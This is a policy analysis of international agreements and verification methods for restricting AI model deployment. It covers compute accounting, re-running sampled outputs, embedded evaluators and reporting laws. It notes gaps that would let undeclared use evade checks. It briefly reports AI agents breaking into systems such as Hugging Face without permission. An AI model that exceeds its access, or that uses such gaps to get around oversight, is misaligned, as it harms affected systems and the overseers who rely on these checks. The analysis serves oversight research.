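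"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, has even less force. Its signatures may put pressure on developers, but they don't oblige any company to restrict a model.

President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police", and its main reported terms are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these terms obliges a company to hold back, narrow or suspend a model. If an auditor reported that a company's controls were too weak for a model already in use, the company could keep serving it. The accord is voluntary, so the government could not enforce a stricter reading in court.

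The accord may still make a later agreement easier. An auditor that worked for several signatories and had permission to pass on warnings could do much of what Alaga and Schuett want from a mutual auditor. The companies would also have to agree to act on the warnings.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the United States and China also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither government's statement commits anyone to restrict a model. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which differ mainly in that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

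The channel resembles the notification step of coordinated pausing but does not include a pause. Its usefulness will depend on details neither statement settles, such as what counts as an incident and who answers at each end, as the investor Stephen Wu points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. He added that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other.

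Suppose an American developer's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack, and a message through the channel could help only if Beijing believed it. Switching off the agents at once would be more convincing than a denial. But the American government would need to know about the incident, identify the model and have the power to make its developer act. The export law behind the Fable 5 order would be poorly suited to agents run by American staff.

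The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the main result on AI was an understanding that people should always be involved in military decisions that use it.

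This loosely restricts how armed forces may use AI. Bessent spoke both of "any military decisions" and of "major military actions", and the second wording would leave many smaller decisions to machines. Xi's wording was broader and vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he called for coordination to keep AI under human control, and does not mention a military rule. The White House had not released its own account when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce* after the meeting.

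For civilian models the meeting changed very little. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips, including chips they rent in other countries. These controls may reduce how many people Chinese developers can serve, but China did not agree to them, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

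### Draft treaties

The most relevant treaty that researchers have drafted is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025). It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous research but lets developers keep serving existing models. Article I would prohibit members from using any means to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

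The draft treaty would therefore stop the next generation of models and leave most of today's standing deployment in place. This makes it easier to accept, since hospitals and software companies would keep the products they rely on. But the treaty would do little about the dangers of current models, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which fell well short of superintelligence.

The treaty would still affect how developers serve models. Members could run some AI infrastructure only under international supervision, because the chips used to answer customers' requests can often train models too. Supervisors would also have to separate permitted from prohibited uses of the same existing model, running on the same chips. A company's engineers could keep using it to write accounting software, but they would probably break the research rules if they used it to design a more capable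 successor.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would be stricter toward non-members than the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent its development in other countries. Scher and colleagues argue that a single failure anywhere could be irreversible. But a country outside the treaty has not agreed to these terms, and "reasonable measures" could cover anything from a trade restriction to something much more dangerous.

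An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the nuclear treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. As its title suggests, it relies on limiting computing power, so it too mainly restricts building new models.

### Two states or many

An agreement between the United States and China would cover the countries that matter most, and each government would have only one other to monitor, but it would leave out developers elsewhere. A French company could keep selling its models to American and Chinese customers. An American company might also try to serve a restricted model from a data centre in a third country, unless the agreement covered companies' foreign operations.

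In the short term, a shortage of chips would limit how much use could move to other countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States and China run 85% of the world's AI chips, all serving customers, and agree to halve this use. That would cut use by 42.5% of world capacity. If other countries could spare chips equal to 5% of world capacity, they could take on only about 12% of the displaced use at first. They would build more data centres later, and the shortage would hardly affect a malicious user who needs only a few answers.

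An agreement among many states could cover those other developers and data centres, but it would take longer to negotiate, and some members would be less able than others to inspect companies. Its success would depend more on where the chips were than on how many states signed. A treaty with 150 members could fail if one country with large data centres stayed out and accepted the business that members turned away. More members would also mean more accusations of cheating to investigate, which could endanger a pause that depends, as in Gan's model, on detecting violations in time.

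Either kind of agreement would leave two gaps. Governments could close services that run published models in large data centres, but they could not find every private copy. They would also need domestic legal authority to make companies comply. An American president could promise Xi that no developer would use a certain model internally, but might have no statutory power to order developers to stop using it. Amodei's November proposal would supply much of that power. A government may therefore need to pass a domestic law before it can make a credible promise to another country.

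The two leading states could sensibly agree first and then make other countries' access to advanced chips conditional on joining the agreement. The United States already uses chip exports as leverage, but so far against China, whose agreement it would need most.

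## Checking that deployment has really been reduced

Rivals can rely on an agreement to restrict their models only if each can check what the other has done. When Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5, anyone with an account could confirm it by sending a request. Outsiders had no such way to confirm OpenAI's September pause, which took place inside its research clusters.

### What an outsider can see

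Someone with an ordinary account can test whether a public model still answers, how many prompts it accepts in an hour and whether a tool such as web search still works. Someone who hasn't been vetted can try to sign up for a restricted model. These tests can't detect use that isn't public. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions cyberattacks and unsafe research as large-scale uses that such tests would miss.

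A promise to reduce deployment can contain five separate claims: which model is running, on which chips, for whom, at what volume and with which tools. Suppose a developer promises to serve its newest model only to 500 vetted customers, from one data centre, without internet tools. Electricity readings would be evidence of the volume but wouldn't identify the customers. Customer records would show who had an account, but not whether the company's own engineers were using another copy elsewhere. Re-running some of the answers could confirm which model produced them, but not that the developer had handed over every answer. Electricity readings would also have been poor evidence of OpenAI's September pause, because the same chips could have kept answering questions that required no tools.

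Baker and colleagues divide the work of a verifier, which might be a government body or an international inspectorate, into four tasks. The verifier must confirm that the developer did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that the developer's known data centres ran no other large-scale work, and that the developer has no large data centres the verifier doesn't know about. The system is about as strong as the weakest of these checks, so perfect records for 40,000 chips are of little use if another 40,000 are running somewhere else.

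These tasks concern the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months, so they suit a treaty better than an 11-day pause or a 14-day wait. Checking every few days instead of every few months would raise a verifier's costs roughly in proportion, and in Gan's model a pause fails if monitoring becomes too expensive.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues group the main checks into six layers. Each layer, if fully developed, could handle all four tasks by itself, so a verifier that used several would have backups.

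| Layer | What it can detect | Cost in secrecy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which model, code and data a chip used | Chips record very sensitive work, though the verifier might receive only a pass or fail | Early versions exist, but probably can't resist a determined state |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips or servers that doesn't match the declared work | Devices copy samples of internal data, and the developer may have to share decryption keys | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
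| Analog sensors | More computing than the developer declared | Power readings reveal fairly little, but checking the declared work requires weights and prompts | Basic meters exist, but the analysis needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about | Low if employees report only violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that conflict with each other or with the declarations | Questions could stray into trade secrets | Could start soon |
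| National intelligence | Hidden data centres and undeclared use | High, because the target doesn't control what spies collect | Already in use |

Features built into the chips could provide the most direct evidence of which model is running. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, and that software could sign a record of each model and the requests it answered. Confidential computing could let a verifier run an agreed test on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the privacy technology group OpenMined.

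However, the verifier would have to trust the same chips it was checking. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own versions of these security features and those of its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after making the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In an agreement between the United States and China, each government might also distrust the other's chip designers and factories.

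Network taps avoid some of this because they are separate devices that both sides can inspect and add to existing machines. But a tap on a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to record random samples rather than all the traffic. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

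*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's connection to the outside world instead. The verifier would timestamp all traffic in and out and record its hash, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the data itself. If the verifier later asked, the developer would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. This seems well suited to checking deployment, since customers' requests and the answers to them pass through that connection. The fingerprints are only raw evidence, however, so the verifier would still have to check that the declared work was genuine and permitted.

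### Compute accounting, step by step

Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as a chip's power use or temperature. A verifier can use them for compute accounting, which compares how much computing a developer's chips did with how much its declared work required.

The developer first declares its chips and what it used them for. The verifier confirms the number of chips and uses electricity meters to measure how many hours they were active. It then calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

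chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its theoretical peak speed that a chip achieves on useful work. If the meters show many more chip-hours than the declared work explains, the developer may have used the chips for something else.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and says it switched off 60,000 of them for 30 days while the other 40,000 served customers. At peak speed, each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. The developer reports using 4.15 × 10²⁵ operations to serve customers. At 40% utilisation, this work takes 28.8 million chip-hours, which is what 40,000 chips provide in 30 days. If the meters also show 28.8 million active chip-hours, they support the claim. If they show 72 million, all 100,000 chips were running, and the reported work leaves 43.2 million chip-hours unexplained.

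The estimate of utilisation is the weak point, because utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, the hardware and the software. If the verifier assumed 30% when the developer was achieving 40%, it would accept 38.4 million chip-hours as explained when the declared work needed only 28.8 million. The 9.6 million chip-hours left over would let undeclared work occupy about 13,000 chips for the whole month undetected. If the verifier assumed 40% and an honest developer achieved only 30%, the same 9.6 million chip-hours would look like a violation.

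Baker and colleagues suggest ways to narrow this margin. The verifier could model the declared work in detail, help the developer run it efficiently, or compare each chip's power use over time with the usual pattern for such work. All three need more research. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect power readings alone to be a poor way to tell what chips are doing if a state is trying to hide it, though temporary access to the code would help.

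A promise to switch chips off is much easier to check than a promise to use them for less dangerous work, because the verifier expects a reading near zero and doesn't need to know how efficient the chips are.

When the numbers don't match, the verifier can ask for an explanation, investigate one site more closely or request access to more information. In an extreme case, it could demand that the developer turn off some clusters during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those clusters, but it could also cut off honest customers because of a bad estimate.

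### Re-running a sample of the work

Compute accounting depends on honest declarations, so the verifier also has to check that the developer did the work it described. The verifier can do this by re-running a small part of that work. The developer keeps a log of prompts, answers and settings. The verifier picks entries at random, runs the prompts through the declared model on computers it trusts, and compares the results with the logged answers.

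Suppose a developer says it has suspended its newest model and now serves everyone with an older one. If 1% of the logged answers came from the newer model, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample covers only the answers in the log, so the verifier also needs compute accounting to look for work the developer left out.

The verifier needs the model's weights and some users' prompts for this check, and no developer would simply hand them to a rival government. Baker and colleagues propose a small, jointly guarded cluster. The verifier would supply and operate the computers, while the developer supervised their use and controlled what information left the cluster. The result could be as short as a pass or fail. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing of this kind "a tall order".

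Baker and colleagues estimate that storing logs would add only about 0.01% to the cost of answering prompts, so the main obstacle is confidentiality. Prompts can contain medical records or state secrets, and some developers let customers choose to have no data stored. To reduce the risk, a developer could delete logs after a few days or keep only a random sample.

Cryptography could in principle prove, without revealing the weights, that a model produced an answer. But *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an extrapolation from existing methods in which the proof for one 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation. Re-running the model is much faster. A verifier can also process the finished answer all at once instead of token by token, which often makes the check three to five times as fast as generating the answer.

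### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, which complicates the comparison. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same model and software and got 80 different answers, even though the model was set to choose the most likely token each time.

The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result. That order depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

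One solution is to make inference exactly repeatable. Baker and colleagues list six sources of variation and a remedy for each, such as recording the random numbers, re-running whole groups of requests together and using whole-number arithmetic. They think this requires little new research. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that it can still slow inference, because chips that must add in a fixed order for every token can't divide up the work in the fastest way. It proposes generating text normally, checking the tokens in a repeatable way, and going back whenever the results differ. Customers increasingly ask for repeatable answers, so some developers may adopt such methods without a treaty.

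Karvonen and colleagues accept some variation and measure it. When a model picks a token partly at random, the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. The verifier uses the developer's seed, so its trusted copy of the model should make almost the same choices. It also feeds in the developer's own answer, so that one early difference doesn't affect every later comparison. At each position, the trusted copy gives every possible token a total, which combines the model's preference with the seeded random number, and picks the highest. The verifier then calculates:

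score = total for the trusted copy's token − total for the developer's token

If the tokens match, the score is zero. If the trusted copy gives its own choice 8.02 and the developer's token 8.00, the score is 0.02, which rounding could explain. A score of 5 would be much more suspicious. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on approved hardware.

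More than 98% of tokens matched in their experiments, which is still too few for a rule that demands a perfect match. If each token had an independent 98% chance of matching, only about one in 430 honest 300-token answers would match completely. But the average score over 300 tokens was enough to distinguish a model almost perfectly from a compressed copy of itself. A completely different model should usually be easier to detect.

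These tests used fairly small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, so the results may not carry over to frontier models that run on thousands of chips. For one of the models, allowing for two types of chip widened the range of results an honest developer could produce and made the smallest change in settings hard to detect. An agreement could reduce this problem by giving the verifier the same type of chip as the developer.

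A mismatch would not prove that a developer had cheated, so a verifier would need to investigate before accusing anyone. Anthropic once found that a bug had been damaging its models' answers for weeks, and some companies that serve the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on a rough measure of tool use.

### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

People can check many claims before the technical methods are ready. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there. This would help establish which chips a developer has, but not what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as deployable now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring.

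*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 verification mechanisms, several of which have precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff and allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member state, which the state has no right to refuse. No member has ever requested such an inspection, so the precedent shows that states will agree to the rule but not how they would react to its use. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Resident auditors at an AI developer could check a short pause more easily than inspectors who visited twice a year.

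Scher's paper is about banned research, but the same methods suit limits on internal deployment, because employees know whether they can still use a model. Suppose a company says that only a team of 50 has access, when 5% of its other employees do too. If the verifier interviewed 60 of those others at random, it would have a 95% chance of speaking to at least one who had access, though that person would still have to answer honestly.

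Whistleblower programmes give employees a reason to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues propose that all relevant employees visit the verifier's office regularly, so that a visit wouldn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. Employees could also say whether the company's declarations about their work were true.

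Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. But a secret project might involve only a few loyal people, and companies will need fewer researchers as AI takes over more of the work. Checks that rely on witnesses may therefore become weaker just as internal use becomes more important.

Scher also considers written statements in which five or more employees from different divisions confirm that the company is following the rules. These would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent cheat. Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful, and Scher includes research on them in his list. Baker and colleagues advise against this research because governments could abuse the technology. Scher acknowledges that governments could also use many of his mechanisms for surveillance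 or political repression.

Interviews are less useful for a rule such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, because employees and inspectors may honestly disagree about which projects count as safety research. Software could review the company's code and the model's prompts and answers for signs of prohibited research. Many developers already screen for other prohibited uses, so Scher expects adding this category to be fairly easy. Proving to outsiders that the screening covers every copy of the model would be much harder.

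For the same reason, Scher and Thiergart think monitoring all inference is generally difficult. They suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely.

The hardest problem is detecting a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret buildings. But a chip registry would probably miss some small groups of chips, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

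### Where the freed chips go

Even a genuine cut in deployment can speed up AI development. In the example above, the developer cut serving by 60,000 chips for 30 days. If it had used those chips for training, they could have performed:

60,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is roughly three times the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. An outsider could confirm that customers had lost access and still not know what the developer did with the chips.

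The comparison has limits, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and a frontier training run in 2026 would probably need much more computing. The chips that serve customers may also be spread across several data centres, with connections too slow for one large training run. But experiments need much less computing than a large training run. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the methods took less than roughly 10²¹ FLOP each to develop. The freed chips could supply that amount more than 60,000 times over.

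An agreement to reduce serving therefore needs a rule on where the compute goes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that a compute threshold can limit either total operations or processing speed, and that the agreement must specify which chips it covers. The choice of limit affects how quickly the verifier must act. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP of new training, the 60,000 chips could reach it in less than five days, long before a monthly inspection. A limit on processing speed would apply from the moment the chips started.

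Requiring the developer to switch the chips off would be the easiest rule to check, using meters, cameras and occasional visits, but it would be expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, 60,000 chips left idle for a month would represent about $86 million of computing.

Another rule could let the chips serve older models but not train new ones. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry customers' text but not the much larger flow of data that a big training run needs. They think this would require only inspections and minor changes to existing technology, and that inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. The limit would suit the draft treaty on artificial superintelligence, but it would do less to stop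 small experiments or the parts of reinforcement learning that consist of running a model.

The most flexible rule would let the developer use the chips for any permitted work it declared, such as safety research. This would waste the least computing but require the full combination of compute accounting and re-running, which isn't ready. Any rule should apply to the chips and not only to the company that owns them, because a developer can rent spare chips to a rival, as xAI does to Anthropic.

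The table below lists checks that could confirm each of four kinds of reduction. A verifier can run tests from public accounts without anyone's permission, but most of the other checks available today work only if the developer or its government gives the verifier access.

| Reduction | Possible today | Needs development | No known reliable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public shutdown | Requests from ordinary accounts, and reports from customers and cloud companies | Re-running sampled answers to confirm which model replaced the old one, and records signed by chips | Private copies of published or stolen weights |
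| User limits | Attempts to sign up without vetting, tests of prompt limits, and inspection of customer records | Compute accounting for total volume, and fingerprints of data centre traffic | Whether approved users pass answers on to other people |
| Tool limits | Tests of the tools a developer provides, and inspection of network connections | Screening of all prompts and answers, with proof that it covers every copy | Tools that customers connect on their own machines |
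| Internal limits | Interviews, whistleblowers, resident auditors, and meters on chips that should be off | Compute accounting, automated code review, and chips that run only approved models | Use of a copy on a few chips that the verifier has not located |

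## Reports and outside monitors

Most technical checks on internal use need more development, so outsiders must rely mainly on people and documents to know whether a developer is keeping a promised restriction. A regulator can read what the developer files, and an evaluator can look inside the company. The public sees only what these parties publish. A rival knows little more than the public, unless both companies admit the same evaluator and let it confirm to each that the other has kept its promise. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could do this if both agreed.

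A developer's report can be honest and still wrong. In its 186-page August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anyone who had asked about the classifiers during those months would probably have received a sincere but false assurance. The report also leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models, an omission thezvi finds odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Cyber capability was a reason for several of the year's restrictions, so readers would need another document to check on those.

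### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague.

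Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic worries that details of its architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for other developers. The lack of customer data matters more for checking a restriction on deployment. If Anthropic promised to serve a model only to vetted customers, METR might not be able to see the customer list. METR is better placed to check a limit on the company's own researchers.

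METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. These terms are better than evaluators might have expected, since Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, for fear of losing trade secrets.

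Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information, and their publication rights are similar to METR's. In October, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio was in the lowest tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access once that review was finished.

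The third evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic says embedded specialists will have access "comparable to an employee's" and will be able to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. That would make the role broader than the one OpenAI has given its evaluators, whose assessments don't cover compliance. But Anthropic and Accenture were still working out the details when they announced the deal in September.

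Johnson reports that by 30 November Anthropic was saying all three organisations had "employee-like access". Anthropic may have moved SecureBio and Accenture to a higher tier since October, or the phrase may cover quite different arrangements. Readers told that an "embedded evaluator" has confirmed something therefore need to know which tier the evaluator was in and whether it needed permission to publish.

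METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, according to its *Featured Research* page, though developers supply access and tokens for using their models. Donations fund METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Accenture has a more commercial position, since it helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and it and Anthropic expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of evaluation. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, a standard Accenture may find hard to meet. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, so even one that takes no money has some reason to keep Anthropic's approval.

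METR's reports go to Anthropic and, after any redactions, to the public. The reported terms don't require METR to alert a regulator if it finds that a suspended model is still running. WPXI reports that Amodei wants Congress to require embedded evaluators. He also suggests that new legislation could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted. With both changes, an evaluator's finding could reach an office with the power to act on it.

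Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people with employee-level access also receive the same large volume of documents that employees do. Krell is probably right about auditing the whole company, but checking one restriction is a much smaller job. Six people could read the access records for a single model and interview some of its users within a few days.

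Evaluators also create a security risk, because they hold secrets from companies that attackers want to steal from. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The six people at Anthropic keep their work separate even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects, which limits what one careless employee could expose.

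### What METR found when it looked inside

METR published a review of Anthropic's research on 5 November 2026. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work began before the October agreement and is separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The review therefore tests what deep access can reveal, but not the new publication terms.

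METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's summary, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evidence included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, code output, spending on running AI agents, staff surveys and internal documents. METR also conducted about 15 interviews. Their scope was wide, but the two sides agreed on it in advance and excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide information.

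METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's index of test results gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI, but called that number very uncertain.

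If the 80% figure is right, monitors most need to watch internal use of AI. If Anthropic is working at twice its old pace, removing 80% of the increase would leave it at about 1.2 times the old pace. This calculation is rough because researchers would keep the code and methods AI had already helped them produce.

An outsider could not have reached METR's estimate from public models. thezvi says that someone looking only at those could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration became clear when METR added models that Anthropic had not released. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

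METR also contradicted its host, Anthropic. It compared public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration under way. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own policy, though the policy measures acceleration from an earlier baseline than METR did. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands, but Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

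The finding has several weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to score, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data.

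The redactions are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on such reviews. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this review, unlike under the October agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could only disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and say whether the conclusions depended on it. METR admits that the public must trust its judgement more than METR would like.

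McCandlish says the missing details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable defence for withholding research methods, but it would be much less convincing for withholding evidence about a restriction. A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from the number of employees who can use it or the date it lost access to a tool. A review of compliance should therefore need fewer redactions than this one, except perhaps for the volume of use or the number of chips.

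METR has also influenced what Anthropic publishes. METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February risk report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in ways that METR's updated review had anticipated. For a 2025 pilot, METR saw Anthropic's draft both with and without redactions, so it knew what readers would not see.

The main difficulty in applying this method to a temporary restriction is speed. METR spent 11 weeks on the November review, far longer than Anthropic's 14-day wait. Evaluators would have to be in place, with access to the right records, before the wait began, as the embedded team at Anthropic already is.

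### What developers must report by law

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examine how far American and European rules reach models that a company uses only internally. They find three gaps: unclear scope, assessments tied to a single point in time, and regulators' inability to see what companies are running. Their analysis dates from January 2026, and New York may have changed details of its RAISE Act since then. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

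| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers, which must also register every two years | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties for models that pose systemic risk |
| Before a release | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Detailed model report to the regulator |
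| On internal use | Confidential summary of risk assessments every quarter | Confidential summary of risk assessments every quarter | Mainly a high-level description of the company's safety processes |
| After a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report required even if the model was never released |
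| Outside check | No independent verification | No independent verification | The Commission can evaluate a model itself |

Both state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and cover internal use separately. A large developer's published framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also review its assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" internally. Neither law defines that word, so a developer could argue that use by a small research team is not extensive.

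European law probably covers internal use too, but less directly. The AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". Its rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market, but a recital treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this covers most models that staff use with tools. They argue that speeding up commercial AI development should not qualify for the Act's exemption for systems built solely for scientific research. If they are right on both points, a developer might owe regulators a detailed report on an internal model. Yet they expect regulators to receive mainly the high-level document for models that never leave the company. Kwon and Casper regard key boundaries of the Act's scope as untested.

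The timing of these reports suits products with clear versions better than internal models. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then trains further every day and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, but if the company considered each change minor, it would not have had to tell anyone. The next quarterly summary would come later and would not include the underlying test data.

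A short restriction could go entirely unreported. A developer could suspend a model for 11 days and restore it between two quarterly summaries, and none of the duties Kwon and Casper describe would clearly require it to announce either step. The European code requires an updated model report when a model's capabilities change materially, and one of its examples is access to additional tools. So a developer might have to report restoring a model's tools, though it would not have had to report removing them. The provider also decides which changes are material.

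Regulators have little chance of noticing what a company leaves out of its reports on an internal model. New York's register will list developers but not the systems they run internally. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Energy Department demand code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask.

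Employees could fill part of this gap. California requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report concerns and monthly updates on any investigation. But this protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover an ordinary engineer who noticed that a suspended model was still answering queries. The New York law has no equivalent protection.

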